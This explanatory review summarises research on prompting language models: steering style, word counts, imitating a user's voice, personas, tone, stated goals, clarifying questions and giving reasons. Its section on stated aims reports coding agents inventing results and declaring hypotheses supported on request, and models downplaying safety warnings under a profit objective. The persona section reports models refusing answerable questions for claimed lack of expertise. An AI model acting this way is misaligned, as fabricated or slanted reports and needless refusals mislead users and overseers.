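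Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 (grade 5.8) and a formality of 0.4, and the user asks for something harder to read. The target is a difficulty of 0.7 (grade 9.9) with the same formality. The model writes a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7.

- The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.32$.
- Miscalibration is $0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25$, because a quarter of the requested change is missing.
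- Orthogonality is $0.3 / \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.71$, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

A user who looked only at reading difficulty would see most of the change they wanted and might be satisfied.

### How far the rewrites missed

The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four scales, picked at random, and described the changes in ordinary words, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The researchers grouped the results into the same levels so that models did not have to guess an exact number. The prompt also told models to change nothing else, even if the text then sounded awkward.

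Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for levels chosen at random. It clearly responded to the requests but usually ended up far from the target. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and even the best model had a median of 0.718.

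That last figure somewhat overstates the side effects. If a user asks for a text to become longer and more formal by equal amounts, and the model only makes it longer, orthogonality is 0.71 even though nothing unrequested has changed, because the text has moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction. Every request involved three scales, so some of the measured orthogonality must come from models that carried out one part of a request more fully than another.

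When requests mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder to read. The two often go together in ordinary writing, and the model was less accurate when asked to separate them. Its median error was 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions, such as making a hospital leaflet more formal but easier to read, and 0.404 for requests to move both in the same direction.

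Models also seem to follow some style requests better than the opposite requests. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives scores out of 100 for simple style prompts, averaged over nine models. Requests for formal writing scored 99.2 and requests for informal writing 41.5, while requests for seriousness scored 98.2 and requests for humour 83.9. The scores combine success at the style with relevance to the question, so an informal reply could have lost marks for either. If a model already writes formally and seriously by default, it can satisfy those two requests by changing almost nothing.

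The four scales only approximate what people mean by words such as "formal". Slang, for instance, affects the formality score only through its parts of speech. As a check, Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare pairs of versions on each scale, such as which was more formal or harder to read. Its answers matched the scores 84 per cent of the time on length, 73 per cent on formality and reading difficulty, and 67 per cent on word variety, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Human readers might well accept some of the rewrites that count as misses.

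### Better wording or more attempts

Rewording the request helped with the amount of change but did little about side effects, measured as orthogonality, which stayed high with every wording. The researchers tried seven alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B, including a request to propose edits before making them. Calibration improved most, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.444, when they added concrete advice, such as to combine short sentences, and dropped the instruction to change nothing else. That instruction had apparently made the model too cautious about the changes the user did want.

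Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. So even a small model can produce a rewrite close to the target, but it rarely does so the first time. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. A user can also ask for four versions and keep the best, but will probably benefit less, because the researchers picked the attempt with the lowest measured error and a user has to judge by reading.

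Retraining the model helped most, although users can't do this themselves. On a simpler test that covered only reading difficulty and formality, retraining cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts. Average orthogonality did not fall, partly because the original model had copied 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The retrained model stopped copying, but its edits had side effects. When asked to make a news story less formal, it wrote that someone was "totally getting roasted" and added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, although the request hadn't called for a harder text.

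### Length limits in newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. Tests of length limits include more recent models, and anyone can check the results by counting. A number is also a clearer target than "less detail".

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a hundred short questions with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They asked each question three times with each of several equivalent instructions. The table gives the share of answers with exactly the right number of words. The average leaves out two Gemini models whose answers were oddly short, perhaps because the researchers' program saved them incorrectly.

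| Instruction | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.2% | 80.7% | 63.7% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words." | 34.0% | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 27.9% | 78.3% | 42.7% |
| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

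Even with the plainest instruction, the models missed the requested word count about half the time. Most misses were small, and in a similar run with that instruction the average error was 0.7 words. An answer of nine words instead of eight is fine for everyday purposes, but not if the text has to fit a form.

The odder instructions caused larger errors. GPT-5.5 answered a question about gold with "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" when told to use exactly five words, and with "Au" when told to use no word count except five. Some of these wordings were clear to human readers. All five people who judged the instructions agreed that the first two in the table required exactly N words, yet the models did 12 points worse with the second than with the first.

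Negative wording is only part of the explanation. The instruction "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" contains no negative, but it lowered the success rate from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent in a test of nine models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 80.7 to 35.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed. In another test, which required answers in a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best. A short, direct instruction is a sensible first choice, but no wording was best for every model and task.

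Negative wording reduced compliance more when the instruction was to use a given word exactly once. Six models did this 77 per cent of the time when the instruction was worded positively and 44 per cent of the time when it used "avoid". With "avoid", they mostly left the word out altogether. A user who writes "avoid mentioning the table more than once" may therefore get a response that doesn't mention the table at all.

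A range was much easier to meet than an exact number of words. Asked for 8 to 12 words, six models succeeded 89 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 74 per cent of the time. These figures probably understate what the best assistants can do, because the researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. Reasoning lets a model draft an answer, count the words and correct it before replying.

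*BeLLMan* (2025) tested summaries of a hundred research papers at requested lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the requested length than smaller ones from the same family, and GPT-4o came closest. Of three wordings tried with Gemma 3 27B, "summarize in exactly N words" worked best, so "exactly" seems worth including even when the user would accept an approximate length.

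### Can a model copy a user's own style?

Few people can describe how they write, which makes it hard to ask an assistant to draft emails in their own voice. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catch Me If You Can?* that settings for tone or formality are too coarse for this and that the natural approach is to give the model samples. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on the writing of 400 ordinary people. In each test, the model received five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another piece by that person, and had to write that piece in the person's style.

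Other programs then checked whether the result matched the person's writing and whether it looked like the work of an AI. These programs were fairly reliable on human texts. For example, those that checked whether two texts had the same author were right 88 to 91 per cent of the time. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly well but had trouble with blogs and forum posts, where people write more freely. Their imitations tended towards a generic tone and remained easy to detect as AI writing. Adding more samples helped only a little.

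*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured the remaining gap using posts by 50 bloggers and a program, trained on millions of Reddit posts, that scores how similar two sets of texts are in style. The main test used Qwen 3 32B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, to generate text.

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
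| A blogger's posts and an imitation based on five samples | 0.508 |
| A blogger's posts and an imitation based on a description of their style | 0.502 |
| A blogger's posts and a text written from the topic alone | 0.484 |

By this measure, the imitations were less like the blogger's writing than a random stranger's posts were. The model did use the samples to write differently for each blogger, but within a narrow range of its own. Two imitations of the same blogger had a similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for imitations of different bloggers. A second model, GLM-4 32B, showed the same gap.

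Sawant concludes that the model's own style is built in and that closing the gap probably requires training, but two models of moderate size are weak evidence for such a general claim. The scoring program may also give weight to features that a user wouldn't care about, such as the habits of people blogging between 1999 and 2004. Another model judged whether each text could be by the same person as a real post. It accepted 31 per cent of the imitations based on samples and 22 per cent of the texts written from the topic alone, but only 30 per cent of the bloggers' own posts, so its judgements are inconclusive.

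One of Sawant's checks shows how easily a test of imitation can overstate a model's ability. When his prompts contained the first sentence of the blogger's real post, the judge accepted half of the texts, even though the model had received no other samples. When he replaced that sentence with a neutral summary, the share fell to 22 per cent. Similarly, a user who pastes in their rough draft will get back text that sounds like them, mostly because it contains their own phrases.

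Stronger evidence that models can imitate a writer's style comes from more elaborate methods. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites two conflicting earlier results. In one, GPT-4o's imitations of particular people failed to fool established authorship tests under several kinds of prompt. In the other, deliberate attacks with open models succeeded up to 78 per cent of the time. So a determined attacker can sometimes get past such a test, but a person who pastes five emails into a chat is doing something much closer to the first case.

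More recent models still have recognisable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared measurable habits of style in their writing and found that every Claude, GPT and Gemini model wrote most like another model from the same company, whatever the kind of text. The comparison covered the models' ordinary writing, not their imitations, but it suggests that each new version inherits a style that writing samples would have to overcome.

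Users may achieve more by editing the instructions than by supplying examples. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) followed 12 people who used an AI tool over three weeks to write introductions to scientific topics for social media. The tool let them edit its prompts and added their earlier introductions as examples. Participants rated editing 11 per cent more useful as they gained experience, and used it partly to guide the style. The added examples brought no significant benefit, though a study of only 12 people could have missed a small one.

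### Expert personas

Many prompting guides recommend giving the model a persona, such as "You are a world-class physicist", in the hope that it will answer physics questions better. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a test of this by Savir Basil, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They gave six models nearly 200 doctoral-level questions and 300 more of similar difficulty, in fields such as science, engineering and law.

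Expert personas usually did not improve accuracy over a prompt without a persona, and it made little difference whether the expert's field matched the question. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Asking models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models given an expert persona in the wrong field sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in more than 10 of 25 attempts for some questions.

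*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy in small open models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematics-expert persona it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

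The same personas improved some other kinds of work. On a test of open-ended tasks marked out of 10, long personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered it for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone. Asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report, the model with a writing persona added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points. A model marked the answers and may have rewarded them for looking professional, although looking professional is part of what makes such an email good.

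These results make sense if a persona mainly affects how a model writes. A model has learned from its training how physicists express themselves, and the word "physicist" is enough to make it write that way, but the word adds no physics to the context. Users may therefore trust an answer more because it sounds like an expert's, even though it is no more likely to be right.

Models can also adopt a role's voice without limiting themselves to what the character would know. According to *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), simply assigning a role didn't limit models' abilities, so a model playing a small child could still reason like an adult. More detailed instructions, such as telling the model to admit when the character wouldn't know, made Gemma and Qwen hold back more. But Gemma's score for the role's voice then fell from 1.39 to 1.12. A third model, OLMo 3 7B Think, hardly changed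 under any of the instructions.

In the Wharton test, by contrast, the toddler role did lower accuracy in most models, so a role can interfere with a model's knowledge without reliably limiting it. Someone who wants a simple explanation can avoid that risk by describing the reader ("Explain this to a ten-year-old") instead of giving the model a child's role ("You are a ten-year-old").

### Polite, rude and emotional wording

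A 2023 paper on emotion prompting reported that models performed better when a request included a remark such as "This is very important to my career". Adding such remarks became popular advice, and people made similar claims about politeness, rudeness and threats. Later tests have found that such wording can change the answers, but doesn't consistently make them better or worse.

People often repeat the claim that rude prompts get better answers. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model got 84.8 per cent right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8 per cent when they were very polite, a difference equal to two of the 50 questions.

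The same researchers, Dobariya and Kumar, repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, *Mind Your Tone: Does Tone Alter LLM Performance?* (2026). Averaged over ten runs, GPT-4o scored 82.6 per cent with very rude prompts and 82.2 per cent with very polite ones, so the gap had almost disappeared. They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, adding flattery and threats to the tones. The models had to answer with only a letter.

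In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used the same four models and 570 MMLU questions but told the models to show their reasoning step by step. The table gives the tones with the lowest and highest accuracy in each study.

| Model | Letter only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) to 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) to 89.0% (rude) |
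| GPT-5 nano | 71.2% (threatening) to 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) to 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) to 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) to 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) to 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) to 88.3% (neutral) |

The best tone for one model was often bad for another, and it changed between studies for the same model. A neutral tone was GPT-4o's best in the first study and its worst in the second, while it was Gemini 2.5 Flash's worst in the first and its best in the second. The two large gaps between tones, of 11 and 12 points, shrank to 1 and 3 points when the models wrote out their reasoning. The phrases that set the tone differed between the studies, so the reasoning may not explain the whole change. But a user who worries about tone would probably gain more by letting the model work through the problem than by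 adjusting the tone.

The reported effect sizes can make small differences look important. With letter-only answers, threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 1.3 points over a neutral tone, with a standardised effect of 1.6, which researchers would normally call very large. That figure divides the average difference by how much the difference varied from run to run:

$$d_z = \frac{1.32}{0.82} \approx 1.6$$

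The effect amounts to seven or eight questions out of 570, which is large only compared with the small variation between runs. The ten runs used the same questions, so they show that the difference recurs on those questions but are much weaker evidence about others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in every run, so repeating the test added no information about that model.

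Polite wording can affect the answer to a single question much more than it affects the average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, beginning either with "Please" or with "I order you". On some questions the success rate differed by as much as 60 percentage points. "Please" did better on some questions and "I order you" on others, and the differences balanced out over the full set. The 60-point differences are the most extreme from a large set, so some of their size is probably luck. Still, a user who tries a polite version once and gets a better answer can wrongly conclude that politeness works in general.

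Results from other studies slightly favour politeness. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts gave lower accuracy than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across three models. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy was fairly stable across tones. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated 22,500 longer replies from five models for qualities such as clarity and depth, rather than accuracy. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 per cent, but the best tone depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

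A prompt's tone seems to affect the length of an answer more than its accuracy. In Kumar and Dobariya's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens in reply to polite prompts and 1,222 to neutral ones, though its accuracy differed by less than a point. GPT-4o wrote 291 tokens in reply to flattering prompts and 223 to rude ones.

However, the researchers' phrases differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", the neutral one asked for a single letter, and the polite one asked the model to read the question carefully. GPT-4o may therefore have given shorter replies to the rude prompts only because they asked for brevity, which a user can request just as well politely.

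## Does stating a goal get a more useful answer?

Stating a goal helps most when the best answer depends on how the user plans to use it. Unlike a polite tone or an expert persona, a goal gives the model information that the question lacked. But it can also lead the model to focus on the wrong things, or bias it towards the answer the user hopes for.

### What a goal adds to a question

Someone who asks how long gloss paint takes to dry might be waiting to add a second coat, rehang a door or put a baby to bed in a freshly painted cot. If only one asker in fifty has a cot in mind, a reply aimed at the typical asker will leave out a warning about fumes, because it would be irrelevant to the other 49. Mentioning the cot rules out most of the other purposes and makes the warning worth including.

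| Message | What it tells the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "How long does gloss paint take to dry?" | Which fact the user wants | How dry the paint has to be, by when, and whether anyone is at risk |
| "I'm painting a cot and the baby has to sleep in it on Friday. How long does gloss paint take to dry?" | The fact, the deadline, and that a baby will breathe near the paint and may chew it | The brand of paint and the number of coats |
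| "I'm painting a cot and the baby has to sleep in it on Friday." | The purpose and the deadline | Whether the user wants a drying time, a choice of paint or advice on whether to start at all |

With the second message, the model can distinguish paint that is dry to the touch from paint that has fully hardened, which takes much longer, and suggest another bed for Friday. The third message might prompt advice the user hadn't thought to ask for, such as which paints are safe for a cot, but it might also prompt a guide to sanding and priming that never gives a drying time. It is usually safer to ask the question and state the goal together, because the question specifies something the reply must include and the goal helps the model decide what else to cover.

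Few experiments add a goal to an otherwise identical question. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) comes close. It took personal questions that models had answered like an oracle, settling the matter instead of encouraging the user to reflect, and added a line about the user's goal. Models gave fewer oracular answers when the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, and more when the user wanted an answer "as quickly and directly as possible". Saying that the user wanted to learn made a small difference. But these lines describe the desired reply as much as the purpose, so they are partly style requests. The experiment doesn't show that a model can infer from a goal what its answer should cover, such as fumes when the user mentions a cot.

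### How often models guess what the user left out

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable interpretations. A capable model can then choose the wrong interpretation and carry it out well.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of them. They then checked the replies of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B against all 20, and counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98 per cent of the replies met it.

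By that standard, the models guessed 41.1 per cent of the missing requirements. The standard is strict, since a requirement met in nine replies out of ten would count as a failure. The differences between kinds of requirement are more informative. Models guessed 70.7 per cent of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that apply only in some circumstances. For example, a travel assistant should mention visas only for trips abroad and warn about the weather only when it could spoil the plan. Someone who asks for a week in China in July may get a good itinerary that mentions neither.

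Developers often give instructions that models don't need. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from existing prompts, the models still met 65.2 per cent of them. Users probably do the same when they ask for a clear, well-organised answer, which they would have got anyway, but don't mention that they have never travelled abroad. The experiment didn't test whether mentioning this would produce the visa warning, but it shows that instructions are most needed for what models would otherwise miss.

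Listing every requirement isn't a good solution either. The models followed each requirement less reliably as prompts stated more of them, up to 19, and accuracy fell by as much as 19 per cent. A goal may convey several requirements more briefly, provided that the model infers the right ones from it. What a model infers can also change when a company updates it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim without being asked to.

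### Giving the details at once or in pieces

A user who has left something out can add it in the next message, but this works less well than including it from the start. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The user first asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then may divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12.

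The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models lost 39 per cent of their score when the information came in pieces. They lost only about 5 per cent when the same pieces came in one message, as a list, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. The table gives the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
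|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to an app | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The comparison even favoured the conversations that gave the request in pieces, because a model could try again after each message and the conversation ended as soon as it got the answer right, while it had only one attempt at the complete request.

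The first piece always contained the user's overall aim, but the models still went wrong because they guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own mistaken answers. Stating a goal therefore doesn't remove the need to state the facts that the answer depends on.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results on each request fell by about 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points. So when users add details one at a time, some will see nothing wrong, while others with the same request will get a useless answer.

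Newer models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on recent models, the average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent. Programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks and found losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and between 19 and 23 for three other models.

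Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss, because large improvements and declines partly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. It helped a great deal with commands to an app but lowered scores in programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

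Repeating everything at the end of a conversation helps, but starting a new chat helps more. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four of the tasks when it got the information in pieces. It scored 76.6 when a final message restated all of it, and 90.9 when it got the same list at the start of a new chat. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. The summary is worth checking first, because the assistant may include its own wrong guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) automates a similar step by having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which also considerably reduced the drop in performance.

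All of these users were simulated, and they didn't behave like real people. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which has a similar set-up, the instructions describe the user as "inherently lazy" and forbid giving more than one piece of a request at a time. Real people often give several details together, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when Laban and colleagues split 31 requests into only two pieces. The simulated users also never changed their minds or forgot to mention things, as real people do.

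### When the assistant asks about the goal

An assistant can also ask what the user is trying to do, but models seldom do so unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could often recognize an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but when given only the question, they overwhelmingly answered it without asking what the user meant. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

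Telling a model to ask questions is only a partial remedy. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models told to do this either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also describes a preference for safe, generic questions. Asking every time would be a nuisance as a permanent setting, though not for a user who wants questions about a single request. Vague questions are unhelpful in both cases. "Can you tell me more about your needs?" leaves the painter of the cot to work out what matters, while the answer to "Will the baby be able to chew the painted parts?" would change the advice.

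Good questions from an assistant make users more satisfied, but they can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three requirements, which stayed on the screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences and got a reply based on their answers. The other half got a reply straight away, based on randomly chosen preferences. Two of each person's three replies broke one of the requirements. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

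| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies after the questions fit people's preferences better. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting a lock that arrives too late. People were also more likely to accept a flawed reply when the mistake was about something the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than when it was about something else (43 per cent). After discussing the installation, for example, they may have assumed that the assistant had got it right.

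Language models drafted the questions and replies in advance, but Zheng and colleagues picked the best questions and checked every paragraph of the replies. Their experiment therefore tests how people react to the questions, not how well models ask them on their own. Their participants also had a list of requirements to check against, which most users don't have. A user could make a similar list of two or three requirements before answering the assistant's questions.

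### How a stated aim can distort the answer

Stating a goal can make the model leave out useful information. Someone who asks about a packet of soup and mentions wanting to gain muscle may hear about protein but not about salt, which matters more if they have high blood pressure. The model may also misread the goal, for instance by assuming that the user wants to gain weight as well. An omission is harder to notice than a misread goal, which the user can see if the reply mentions it.

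A stated aim can also affect which warnings a model passes on. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models review company documents containing an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the reporting threshold. Each model reviewed the documents with and without a statement in the system prompt that its primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability. The statement raised the share of replies that accepted the reassuring explanation by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent.

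The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning more than 99 per cent of the time, with or without the profit objective. The objective's effect varied by model, from shifts of more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini to almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model raised unambiguous warnings, whatever its objective.

According to So, the shift came from the direction of the objective, because an objective about safety had no effect in a follow-up test with four models. The evidence for this is mixed. Telling the models to use "sound business judgment" increased permissive replies by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.3 points for profit, although that phrase doesn't favour either conclusion as plainly as profit does. The safety objective may have made no difference because the models were already cautious. The objectives were also given in the system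 prompt, and an objective in a user's message might carry less weight.

Expressing hope or doubt has a smaller effect, at least in medical questions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and a patient's question. The question was either hopeful ("Does X work for Y?") or doubtful ("Does X not work for Y?"), and some versions mentioned a relative's good or bad experience. A model's answers to the hopeful and doubtful questions agreed about what the trials had found 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when the researchers asked the hopeful question twice.

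So the wording accounted for about four points of disagreement, while nearly 24 points occurred even when the wording was the same. If a patient rephrases a question and gets a different answer, the difference is most likely due to chance. The effect of wording grew when the patient kept pressing the same view over several messages. These figures measure how often answers disagreed, not how often they moved towards what the patient hoped.

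Asking outright for a particular conclusion is far riskier. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run programs, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the same survey data 20 times. When the prompt described a researcher with anti-immigration views, the agents chose different methods, but their estimates and conclusions didn't shift overall. When the prompt told them to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90 per cent of its reports, up from 10 per cent. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had stopped applying the rule for deciding what they meant.

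*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar failure. When prompts encouraged the same two agents to confirm a published result, they were at least as accurate overall as before. But when an analysis couldn't be completed, they stopped saying so and invented plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

These experiments suggest stating a purpose without a preferred answer. "I'm deciding whether to take this drug for my back pain" tells the model what the information is for, while "I'm hoping this drug will fix my back" adds only a conclusion to agree with. Someone who asks for supporting evidence, perhaps for a debate speech, shouldn't treat the reply as a judgment of which side is right.

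### When a direct question is enough

Stating a goal adds little when the answer is the same for every purpose. An expiry date doesn't depend on why someone wants to know it. Neither does the amount of sodium in a packet, which P10 in the study of blind users proposed simply asking for. A direct question also gives the user a fact to compare with another packet or check with someone else. A user who also needs help interpreting the number can ask for both in one message: "How much sodium is in a serving, and is that a lot for someone with high blood pressure?"

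Users can probably also ask independent questions in separate messages. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate ten-sentence documents from German, either all at once or two sentences at a time, and found no loss of quality when the sentences came in pairs. The earlier translations stayed valid as new sentences arrived, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changed the whole answer. Someone reading a food label can therefore ask about the sodium now and the expiry date later, but should mention an allergy before asking for a recipe.

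## Does giving reasons, or asking for them, improve the answer?

Giving a reason for an instruction can help an assistant apply it to cases the instruction doesn't cover, although few experiments have tested this directly. Asking the assistant to reason before it answers once greatly improved answers to maths and logic problems, but most assistants now reason unprompted, so the request adds little.

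### How a reason extends an instruction

A reason explains a single instruction, whereas a goal explains what the whole answer is for. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing requests for Claude, compares the bare instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with a version which explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. It recommends the second version because Claude can generalise from the explanation.

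Suppose a user asks for a recipe without ellipses because a speech engine will read it aloud. The instruction alone rules out three dots after "simmer gently", but it allows an arrow between two oven temperatures and a table of quantities. The reason counts against those too, because the engine may skip the arrow and read the table as a string of numbers. The reason can also narrow the instruction. If the user later asks for a printed version, the dots no longer matter.

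When an instruction's purpose conflicts with its wording, a model has to decide how much weight to give the purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested this with rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. The models rated how strongly they agreed that a customer had broken the rule.

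| Customer | Against the wording? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Brings a friend to lunch | No | No |

Both the wording and the purpose affected every model's ratings, as they did for 115 people who judged the same cases. In a later experiment with four smaller and newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, the wording had roughly twice as much influence as the purpose. These models were judging other people's behaviour, not following a user's instructions. But if they treat instructions the same way, "no noisy animals" would exclude the parrot more reliably than "no dogs, because they're noisy".

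Under one developer specification quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), an assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but should never pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor implies.

### Tests with and without the reason

The restaurant experiments can't show how much a reason adds, because every rule came with its purpose. Measuring that requires giving the same instruction with and without the reason, and few tests do this. A blog post, *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026), describes one informally. The instruction was to turn off coloured text when running commands, and the reason was that colour codes waste tokens. Models failed to follow the instruction in roughly "a few percent" of cases without the reason and in one or two with it. The post gives no method or number of trials, so the difference could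 be due to chance.

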